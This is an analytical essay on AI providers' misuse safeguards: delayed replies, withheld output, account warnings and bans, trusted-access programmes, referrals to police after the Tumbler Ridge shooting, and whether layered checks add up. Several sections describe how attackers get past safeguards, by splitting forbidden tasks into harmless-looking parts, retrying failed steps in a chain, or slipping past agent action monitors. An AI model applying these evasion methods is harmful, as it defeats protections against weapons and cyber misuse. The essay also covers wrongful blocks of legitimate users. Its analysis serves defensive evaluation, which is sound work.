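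A rate limit normally depends on how much an account uses the service, regardless of what the user asks, but it can also result from suspected abuse or fraud. In June 2026, Codex users reported that they were using up their allowance unusually fast. Pulsetic's *Incident #4954* (2026) reproduces status updates in which OpenAI attributed some of the reports to abuse and fraud prevention systems that had wrongly limited certain accounts. Those users could not have known from the limit alone that an automated system suspected them.

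A pause for approval applies to an agent's actions, as with the monitor that OpenAI added for Astra. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* advises users to compare the monitor's findings with what they wanted the agent to do before letting it continue. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding back each action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the task does not undo the action. With a delayed reply, by contrast, the check finishes before the user sees the text.

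### How OpenAI holds back a reply

In its guide for developers, OpenAI calls delayed streaming an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" for a user who may be violating its policies. OpenAI holds the stream while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins if the checks pass; otherwise the request stops and the user sees no text.

OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait, since a user who sees nothing may assume the app has frozen. Developers may also need to adjust how long their software waits. If an app gives up on requests after five seconds, a request with a six-second check would fail even if it passed the check.

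A wrongly suspected user whose response is delayed loses a little time but still gets an answer from the model they chose, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a delay than for a block.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a more detailed help page on the checks for its API and Codex. Codex users would see the notice "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The reply would continue if it passed; otherwise, they would see "This content can't be shown". For API customers, the page mentioned only that requests might take longer, so a person using another company's app built on the API might be unable to tell a check from a slow server.

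The page gave two triggers: the content of the current request or response, and recent account activity, specifically a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's automated systems had identified as potentially risky. An account with such activity could have every request to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra checked for a time, whatever the subject.

For example, a security analyst might study malware in Codex on Monday. On Tuesday, she asks for help aligning the buttons on a web page, and the notice appears. OpenAI is checking this harmless request because of her malware work. It also planned to apply these account-level checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so her work in one could slow responses in the other.

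A trigger based on volume disadvantages people who do a lot of legitimate security work. The probe Google DeepMind tested for Gemini wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security requests. If OpenAI's systems had the same error rate, an analyst who sent 300 harmless requests in a week would get about 20 flags.

The checks had no fixed duration. They ended once the account's recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period was over, but new activity that looked risky could extend that period. An analyst whose work keeps getting flagged might therefore stay under checks for as long as she does that work. She could report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but OpenAI warned that this would not immediately remove account-level checks.

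These checks were milder than the account-level checks OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because affected users had to wait but kept access to the stronger model.

By the end of July, OpenAI had shortened the help page. The new version no longer described the triggers, the account-level checks or how long those checks lasted, and it no longer mentioned the option to retry on a faster model. It said only that a check might delay a response and that the product might not return the content.

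OpenAI may have changed its practice or only the description. Its July 9 system card still listed additional monitoring among the measures it could apply to an account, and still mentioned the retry option. That suggests the practice outlasted the June page, but the card predates the shortened version. The June page is therefore the best public description of how the account-level checks worked, though they may work differently now.

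### Small on average, large for some accounts

Neither version of the help page gives the length of a check or the share of requests affected. Suppose that a check takes 6 seconds and that a provider runs it on 2% of requests. The average delay is then

0.02 × 6 seconds = 0.12 seconds

The checks delay 2% of requests by 6 seconds and the rest not at all, an average of 0.12 seconds per request. For an account under continuous checks, every request takes 6 seconds longer.

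The difference grows when an agent does the work, because one job can involve dozens of requests to the model. If a coding agent sends 50 requests one after another from an ordinary account, one is checked on average, which adds 6 seconds. Under continuous checks, all 50 are checked, which adds 50 × 6 = 300 seconds, or five minutes.

This delay would barely change the provider's average response time. If accounts under continuous checks made one in every thousand requests, they would add about 0.006 seconds to the average for the whole service. To find out how much the checks delay legitimate users, a provider would need to look at the slowest accounts separately.

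### Text that the user never sees

The user sees a model's refusal, but when a provider withholds a response, the model may have written some or all of an answer that the user never sees.

Billing records sometimes show that a model wrote text that was then withheld. If a model is stopped partway through a reply that isn't streamed, Anthropic's API omits the partial text, but the usage record still lists the number of tokens that model wrote. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which covers OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, customers pay for the tokens a model generated before a filter stopped it. The service checks text before releasing it by default, so customers can pay for text they never receive.

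Sometimes there is no hidden text because a classifier stops the request before the model writes anything. Anthropic also returns an error when an input fails its validation checks. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model keeps writing while a stream is on hold, so a user who gets no answer can't tell whether the model wrote one.

If the provider withheld a full answer, the model's training had not led it to refuse, and a separate check blocked the answer. The answer may still have been harmless, but the user would need to read it to know whether the check was right.

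If a user believes the request is allowed, OpenAI recommends trying again with a narrower scope. For security work, that means asking for a defensive result, such as fixing a flaw, and leaving out exploit details the result doesn't require. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. But it can change whether the request passes the check, so a successful second attempt doesn't show that the first one broke a rule.

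### Checking a reply while the user reads it

If a provider checks a reply only after it is complete, the check can cover the whole text, but a user who watched the reply stream has already read most of it. A check that runs during streaming can act sooner, but it has to assess an unfinished reply. Holding back the whole reply until the check is finished avoids both problems but makes the user wait.

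Suppose a model writes a 1,200-token answer at 60 tokens per second, and each check takes one second. If the provider holds the whole answer, the user sees nothing for 21 seconds. If the provider checks and releases the answer in chunks of 120 tokens, the first words appear after 3 seconds. But if the answer turns harmful at token 900, the provider will have released the first 840 tokens by the time the check fails. Those tokens may look harmless by themselves but still be useful as the first part of harmful instructions.

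By default, Microsoft and Amazon both check responses in chunks before sending them to the user. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that this adds some delay but is more accurate than sending the text immediately and checking it in parallel. Microsoft also offers the parallel method to customers who want speed, and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (around 170 words) of the violating text.

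Microsoft advises developers who choose the faster mode to have their apps remove text the filter has rejected. This can work in an ordinary chat window, since a model often writes faster than people read, but it doesn't work against someone whose software saves each word as it arrives.

OpenAI leaves a similar choice to developers who use its Guardrails toolkit to add checks to their own apps. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that the toolkit finishes every check before showing any output by default, but that violating content "may briefly appear" if developers turn on streaming. For its own GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models, OpenAI streams most replies normally and pauses one only when activation classifiers detect signs of harm. This keeps most replies fast, but users may already have read part of a reply by the time it is paused.

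OpenAI warns that, for customers with zero data retention, a policy error may arrive partway through a streaming reply. The reply can then end in the middle of a sentence, and developers have to watch for such errors even after text has begun to appear.

Anthropic's instruction to discard partial output makes sense even if the output contains nothing harmful, because an incomplete answer can be worse than none. For example, an administrator might ask for a script that replaces a server's firewall by switching off the old one and then starting the new one. If a classifier stops the reply between those two steps and an agent runs the part it received, the server is left without a firewall.

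A developer's software can delete the first half of a reply after receiving it, but this does little to prevent misuse, because a person who has read the text may remember it and an attacker will keep it. To prevent misuse, the provider has to stop the text before it leaves the provider's systems.

### What a delay establishes

The notice appears while the check is still running, so, as OpenAI states, it does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

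If the content of a request triggered the delay, the user can conclude at most that an automated system flagged something in the request or the draft reply for further checking. A delay triggered by recent account activity is not evidence about the current request. The June notice was the same in both cases, so the analyst with the web page might waste time looking for something suspicious in her question about buttons.

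Some models and older versions of the apps used a different notice: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". This wording at least indicated a pattern across conversations, but it sounded much more like an accusation, even though it too described automated flags.

The outcome of the check is better evidence than the delay. Suppose a provider delays 1,000 requests because of their content, and 16% of them are harmful, the same share as in the earlier example of flagged requests. The further check stops 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones:

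| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 160 | 840 | 16% |
| Then withheld | 128 | 42 | 75% |
| Then released | 32 | 798 | 4% |

With these invented numbers, if a delayed request is eventually answered, a reviewer should be less suspicious of it than when it was first flagged. A provider that counted every delay against an account would be ignoring the result of its own check. A withheld response is stronger evidence against the account, but one in four would still be withheld by mistake.

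### Retrying on a faster model

The June notice also had an option for users who didn't want to wait for the check to finish. They could send the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable than Sol and Terra and didn't use the additional checks. Unlike the default fallback in the Claude apps, the switch was optional, and OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently change models through this control.

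OpenAI can delay a request for safety reasons and then offer Luna, a weaker model that skips the delay. This may seem odd, and the usual defence, that a weaker model can do less harm, only partly applies. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, so it doesn't consider Luna harmless.

Luna keeps the safety reasoner, which can still block a reply, and its own training seems to work about as well as Sol's. In OpenAI's tests of the models alone, Luna answered 94.6% of the most dangerous biology prompts safely, and Sol 94.3%. On cybersecurity prompts from real traffic, Luna scored 98.6% and Sol 98.1%.

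As with a fallback to Opus 4.8, an attacker gains very little from the retry, because anyone can choose Luna from the start. If Luna is too dangerous to run without the additional checks, OpenAI would have to add them to Luna, because removing the retry button wouldn't solve the problem.

The option's value to legitimate users depends on the task. The analyst loses little if Luna lines up her buttons, but if she is looking for an error in a large program, a weaker answer could delay her far longer than the check would. The notice didn't include an estimate of how long the check would take, so she had to choose without knowing whether a retry would save her two seconds or two minutes.

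## Account warnings, restrictions and bans

A provider that examines one request at a time can miss a harmful project whose steps all look ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so the provider could recognise the fraud only by looking across many conversations.

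Providers therefore also track what an account does over time, and can warn the user, restrict the account for a while or ban it.

### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, and whether a provider could detect this. They needed questions that a weak model can't answer, that a well-guarded model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 generated 4,800 candidate questions based on an existing test of hazardous knowledge. After filtering, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

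GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly, so it got only 1.3% right. The best of four ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting was less useful against models with weaker safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7% right when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did. Attackers therefore have more reason to split their requests as models get better at refusing. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and answering them correctly is much easier than building a working weapon.

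Brown and colleagues compared ways of detecting the attacks by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

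They then had the detectors judge users instead of single prompts. Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones and gave them to a model together:

| Detector | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

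The larger model gained much more, presumably because it is better at working out how the parts fit together. But at 0.86 it would still rank an innocent user as more suspicious than an attacker in about one pair out of seven. False positives also rose considerably when harmful prompts were only a small share of an attacker's activity, as seems likely when the attacker also uses the account for everyday things.

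The harmless users in the study also asked about hazardous subjects, using questions that models readily answer, which makes the test closer to the practical problem of telling specialists from attackers. However, Brown and colleagues labelled users by which set of questions their prompts came from, so the test doesn't show whether a detector can recognise intent. The defence also depends on connecting all of a person's requests, which someone can split across several accounts.

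### OpenAI's warnings to developers

OpenAI introduced a warning system for developers when it released GPT-5. A classifier assigns each request a level of risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue after a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and three of them keep asking how to make a toxin. OpenAI receives all the students' requests from one customer, the company. If the company can't identify the three students in time, the other 49,997 could also lose access to the tutor.

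Safety identifiers are meant to prevent this. The company turns each student's email address or username into a code (a hash) and sends it with every request from that student. OpenAI can see which requests belong together without learning the student's name, and the company can look up whose code it is. OpenAI recommends the codes for products with individual users but doesn't require them. The codes don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so the company has to send the same one each time, or one student's requests will look like several people's.

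OpenAI restricts access under different rules for biology and chemistry than for cybersecurity:

| | Identifier block (biology and chemistry) | Temporary limit (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High confidence" policy violation | Suspicious activity above set thresholds |
| Who loses access | The user behind one identifier | One user, or the whole organisation if it sends no identifiers |
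| Human review | Not mentioned | Before OpenAI limits one user |
| Duration | OpenAI can't currently undo it | Seven days, unless support restores access sooner |

The restriction lasts seven days under the cybersecurity rules, whereas under the GPT-5 rules an organisation usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before it loses access.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual identifier. It makes no such promise for organisations without identifiers, and says more generally that it may limit access while it reviews activity. A company that never set up identifiers could therefore lose access for all its users before anyone at OpenAI has reviewed the activity.

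The identifier block is harsher on the individual. Suppose OpenAI wrongly blocks a nurse who uses a medical app to ask about poisonings. Even if OpenAI later agrees that her questions were legitimate, it has no way to unblock her identifier. The app's developer could issue a new one, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. In the same guide, OpenAI says it may restrict or block identifiers with "risky or suspicious" biology or chemical activity. That sounds much weaker than "high confidence", which seems a suitable standard for an irreversible penalty. The two standards may apply to different penalties, since a restriction is milder than a block, but OpenAI doesn't say which applies to which.

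It's also unclear how far these rules apply to newer models. OpenAI still refers to GPT-5 when describing them, although the code examples beside them use GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Restrictions in ChatGPT

OpenAI can act directly on consumers' accounts because there is no developer between them and the company. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM), that OpenAI may temporarily suspend their accounts, and that repeated violations may lead to permanent removal.

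OpenAI announced a similar approach to violence in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A novelist writing a brutal crime scene could presumably trigger this too, so starting with a penalty that ends by itself makes sense.

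OpenAI may ban someone without warning them first. If the trained staff who review flagged accounts find an offence that justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones.

### Accounts without stored conversations

OpenAI can't review the past conversations of customers with zero data retention, so it relies more on assessing individual requests. It can return an error for any request its systems classify as potentially suspicious, in addition to the account limits that apply to everyone.

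A hospital might insist on zero data retention to protect patient records. Suppose its security team discusses a planned test of the hospital's own network on Monday, then asks for help with an exploit in a new conversation on Thursday. A check on Thursday's request can't take Monday's conversation into account and may block legitimate work.

OpenAI can still restrict one of these customers, or one of a customer's users, if suspicious activity passes a threshold. It must therefore keep some record of past flags, presumably without the text that caused them. Such a record is weaker evidence than a stored conversation, because nobody can later check whether five flags came from five dangerous requests or from one pasted document. Anthropic's test system, which leaves conversations in the customer's own storage, is meant to look for patterns while keeping the conversations private.

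### Five flags in 20 requests

Repeated flags seem like much better evidence than one flag. Suppose a provider reviews any account with five or more flags in 20 requests. If a classifier flags each request with probability *p*, and the flags are independent of one another, the chance that an account reaches the limit is

P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 4

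Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 requests get a flag. The sum gives the chance of four flags or fewer, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of five or more. The results for four invented users are:

| User | Chance of a flag per request | 5 or more flags in 20 | 10 or more flags in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.05% | About 1 in 2 trillion | Practically zero |
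| Legitimate security specialist | 25% | 58.5% | 1.4% |
| Attacker who asks openly | 50% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Attacker who splits the task | 10% | 4.3% | Under 0.001% |

An ordinary user almost never reaches five flags, but the specialist does so more often than not, because five is her average (25% of 20). Reaching the limit is therefore overwhelming evidence that an account doesn't belong to an ordinary user, but very weak evidence of whether it belongs to a specialist or an attacker. The open attacker is only 1.7 times as likely as the specialist to reach the limit (99.4 ÷ 58.5). If there are 100 specialists for every open attacker, about 59 specialists will reach the limit for each open attacker who does.

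The pattern shows what field someone works in, which a provider could also have learned by asking her.

Raising the limit to ten flags helps distinguish the open attacker from the specialist, because he is now 42 times as likely as she is to reach it. But he also escapes four times out of ten, and a specialist who sends 300 requests a week, or 15 sets of 20, has about a 19% chance of reaching ten flags in at least one set. The attacker who splits his task is less likely than the specialist to reach either limit, so counting flags alone could restrict her and miss him.

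The trillion-to-one figure for ordinary users is also misleading, because flags on one account are often not independent. One document, such as the school secretary's email, could set off the classifier again with every later message. An ordinary user would then reach five flags if the first one came within her first 16 requests, which has a probability of about 0.8%. Among a million ordinary users, around 8,000 would cross the limit because of one document each. A provider can avoid most of these cases by counting flagged documents or conversations instead of flagged messages.

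A reviewer can distinguish these cases much better by reading the conversations than by relying on a count. The conversations might include a signed testing contract, the same email pasted five times, or a user who keeps asking how to avoid being caught.

### Trusted access

Providers restrict a person's account because of doubts about their past requests. With trusted access, by contrast, the provider reviews the person first and then applies looser checks to their requests.

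A review of the person can provide stronger evidence than the flags. In the last example, there were 100 specialists for every open attacker. If a check of identity and employment admits all of the specialists but only one attacker in 20, verified users include 2,000 specialists for every attacker. Five flags raise the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 1.7, while passing the check lowers them by a factor of 20. A provider that restricted verified users for five flags would give priority to the weaker evidence.

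OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme grants narrow approvals. Approval at the level called Daybreak Blue covers a specific person or service, workspace or project, model and product. If OpenAI approves a tester through her employer, the approval doesn't extend to her private account. The specialist cyber models need a separate approval, Daybreak Red. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates at its highest level of cyber capability, customers must also list the network addresses their requests will come from, so that a stolen password is less useful. OpenAI has a similar programme for the life sciences.

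Approval establishes who someone is and what work they generally do, but it can't establish that a client has agreed to a particular test. OpenAI leaves that check to the customer. It advises organisations whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed action with the agreed scope, refuse anything outside it, and have a person approve ambiguous steps.

Approval doesn't automatically bring zero data retention either. Customers who want both need a separate agreement.

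A student who finds flaws in her spare time may be as honest as a consultant at a large firm, but she can't show a reviewer an employer or a list of clients.

### How many accounts providers ban

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its count was 1.45 million for the previous six months and, according to Anthropic (2025), 690,000 for the six months before that. The table shows the results of appeals in three periods. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025), and the late 2025 appeal figures come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that quotes Anthropic's disclosures.

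| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each of these periods, but appeals succeeded about three times as often in 2026 as in late 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse bans. The percentages are approximate because some decisions may concern appeals or bans from an earlier period.

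These figures don't show what share of bans were wrong. If only the users who won their appeals had been wrongly banned, the error rate in 2026 would be 0.4%. That is implausible, because some wrongly banned people will have moved to another chatbot instead of appealing. If the appeals were typical of all bans, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That is implausible too, because someone running a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal for each of them, so the appeals probably contain more than their share of mistakes. A provider could get a better estimate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

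Appeals succeed more often on social media and other online platforms. The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. That figure includes decisions about single posts, which may well be easier to get wrong than account bans.

The totals also don't measure how many people used Claude dangerously. The reasons for a ban listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated violations of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and creating an account from an unsupported location. A student who signs up in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can be banned without asking it anything harmful. Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million by reason, so the nearly eightfold increase could be due largely to fake or unsupported accounts.

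OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests for user data and for reports of child abuse material, but not for bans or appeals.

### A ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detection identified a ChatGPT account. Its messages included troubling descriptions of violent scenarios, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Reviewers found that the account had violated the company's policies, and OpenAI banned it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral.

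On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old account holder killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then went to a local secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them earlier. According to the German broadcaster DW, the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

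She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named her as the suspect. Because a ban applies to an account, it keeps a person out only if the provider recognises them when they return.

News reports give different versions of the threshold OpenAI used for referrals in 2025. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent" plan for serious physical harm, while eWEEK has "credible and imminent". A believable plan with no date would be enough for a referral only under The Standard's version.

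OpenAI had changed its rules by the end of February. It told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In April, it explained that its criteria are flexible enough to account for users who might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. It still describes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

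The 2025 ban shows that reviewers found a serious breach of the rules, but not that OpenAI knew what would happen. Most of the users banned for violent content presumably never attacked anyone, and the ban doesn't show that reviewers could have told this user apart from them. OpenAI's later statement has the same limitation, because a rule that would have caught this account might also catch thousands of harmless ones, and OpenAI hasn't said how many.

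### Suspensions over biological weapons

A second dispute concerned ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that hundreds of people had asked such questions since the summer of 2025 and that some had received detailed instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts and didn't report any of them to the authorities.

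The investigation relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the cases. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the same investigation, people who knew of the exchanges found it unclear whether the users were really trying to make weapons or testing what chatbots would say. The suspensions don't show which they were doing, because a security researcher, a bored teenager and a would-be poisoner can all violate the same policy with the same question. A provider has good reason to stop helping each of them.

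One case looks different because a user who asked how to make a poison also wrote something about killing his parents. That is direct evidence of possible intent and identifies the people in danger, which a technical question alone does not. He could have been joking or provoking the model, but the police can find that out much more easily than an AI company can. If the account of the case is accurate, a ban alone does not seem to have been enough.

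### When to tell the police

The requirement that harm be imminent works badly with a ban. Someone may write about violence in June and start planning an attack in November. If the provider bans the account in June, it can't see the planning unless it finds the person's next account. It may therefore never get evidence of an imminent attack, and has to decide whether to make a referral while the evidence is incomplete.

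Police may also have information that the provider lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address or a registered gun, so an account that looks only mildly worrying to OpenAI could alarm an officer who knows the household. This is a strong argument for referring some cases that a provider wouldn't consider conclusive. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, notes that the authorities are also investigating mental health support and access to weapons in the Tumbler Ridge case.

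The argument against a low threshold for reporting users to police is that many people write about violence without intending any. They include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, and people angry after a breakup. A visit from armed police can be frightening or dangerous, and people who fear one may stop talking about violent thoughts, even to a system that could direct them to help. Too many weak reports could also make the serious ones harder to find.

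OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect a lower threshold for referral, more users or better detection. To judge the threshold, an outsider would need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for violence without a referral, and how often the police found a real danger. Those two figures would be more useful than another total in OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, which the company plans to publish in early 2027 and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, update every six months.

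People also disagree about who should set the threshold. Eby has said it is unacceptable for companies to decide by themselves whether to report such concerns. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law doesn't require AI companies to report most requests about weapons or poisons, so companies there largely do decide for themselves. Companies argue that they need flexibility to deal with threats without restricting legitimate users, but they could have flexibility in how they review a case without deciding alone what counts as reportable. A legislature could, for example, require no report for five virology flags alone, but require one when a user states an intention to hurt an identifiable person and a trained reviewer finds the statement credible, even if the user hasn't given a date.

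OpenAI sends reports of child abuse material by a different route, through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI submitted 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, though several can concern the same user. A similar body for threats of violence could compare reports from different providers and notice when someone banned by one had moved to another. Its reviewers would have a harder task, though. Abuse material is illegal in itself, but a violent conversation often breaks no law, so they would have to judge what the person is likely to do.

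## Several layers together: does protection add up?

Every layer misses some misuse, and providers count on the other layers to catch it. The usual argument for layering is that the chance of getting past all the layers is the product of the chances of getting past each one. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds. Multiplying the layers' failure rates answers this only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a request that got past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

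### When the layers miss the same requests

Suppose that 5% of harmful requests get past all three layers, such as the steps of a fraud that each look like ordinary bookkeeping. If each layer still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, it misses about 5.3% of the others. All three layers almost never miss the same one of these, so the total that gets through is about 5.01%. That is fifty times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the three miss rates.

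Improving the layers may not help much either. If all three caught all of the other requests, the total would fall only from 5.01% to 5%. An attacker who discovers which kind of request gets through can also send only that kind.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

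Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, looked for the same effect in checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. One layer consisted of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were language models that judged each proposed action. These are the results for 560 actions that the checks should have stopped:

| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
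|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have done equally well:

*n* = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(typical share missed by one)

For the two judges, *n* is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The three layers in the invented example also have an *n* of 1.3. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same one. Part of the overlap arises because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that this explains between about a third and three-fifths of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured.

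A layer's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but three judges together were already catching every action the new rules caught.

The fixed rules did well alongside a judge because the two work very differently, but the rules aren't a general solution. They missed 53% on a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that the standard rules weren't written for. Also, nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

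*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against automated attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without safeguards, the main attack worked on 74% of harmful tasks. One safeguard, a classifier, reduced this to 3% by itself. All seven together reduced it to 2.3%, but the difference between the classifier alone and all seven was too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the other safeguards had almost no effect on the attackers' prompts. A second kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

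They also removed the strong classifier, tested each of the remaining six safeguards alone, and used the results to predict how often an attack would get past all six. Attacks on the assembled system succeeded 10 percentage points more often than predicted. Commercial models and safeguards are much stronger than these, so the rates don't apply to them, but a provider that tests its layers one at a time could also underestimate how often attacks succeed.

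For biology, OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap by training GPT-5.6 separately from its classifiers and offline checks, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The published figures don't show how well this works. In separate tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 5.7% of the most dangerous biology prompts unsafely, and the monitor missed 5.2% of high-risk biology examples. If both rates applied to the same requests, about 0.3% would get past both layers with independent failures, and up to 5.2% with maximum overlap.

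Training the layers separately can't fix a gap in the policy they all enforce. When testers of Fable 5.1 split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits, the model and the classifier both correctly allowed each one. Account history and identity checks are more likely to catch such cases because they use other information.

### Wrongful blocks add up too

If any layer can stop a request, a harmless request has to get past all of them. With three independent layers that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, the total is

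1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

Overlapping errors are an advantage for harmless requests, because if all three layers wrongly flagged the same ones, the total would stay at 1%. Ideally, two layers would wrongly flag the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones, which is hard to arrange.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the combined safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from testing each safeguard separately. One likely reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before the next one processes it. The test prompts were presumably much closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful than ordinary traffic is, so a commercial service would wrongly refuse a far smaller share.

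Miss rates combine differently in the cascades that Anthropic and OpenAI use. A simple cascade blocks a request only if both checks flag it. This reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses, because a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. If each check misses 10% of harmful requests independently, the pair misses 19%. A cascade of two classifiers therefore counts as one layer when miss rates are multiplied across layers.

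### A chain of steps

OpenAI also gives an argument for layering that doesn't require any layer to be nearly perfect. The GPT-5.6 system card states that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps" and describes barriers placed along that chain. If one safeguard misses a step, another can still prevent the harm by stopping a later step.

OpenAI expects a model to need dozens to hundreds of turns to give meaningful help with a severe cyberattack, such as breaking into industrial control systems, attacking international banking, or finding a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself between widely used systems. It reasons that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model will perform worse and the attacker's costs will rise exponentially.

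Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a safeguard stops 10% of attempts at each. An attacker who gets one try per step completes the chain with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This low success rate depends on the attacker having to give up or start again after a failure. If he can retry the failed step, the safeguard only raises the number of attempts he needs from 50 to about 56 on average.

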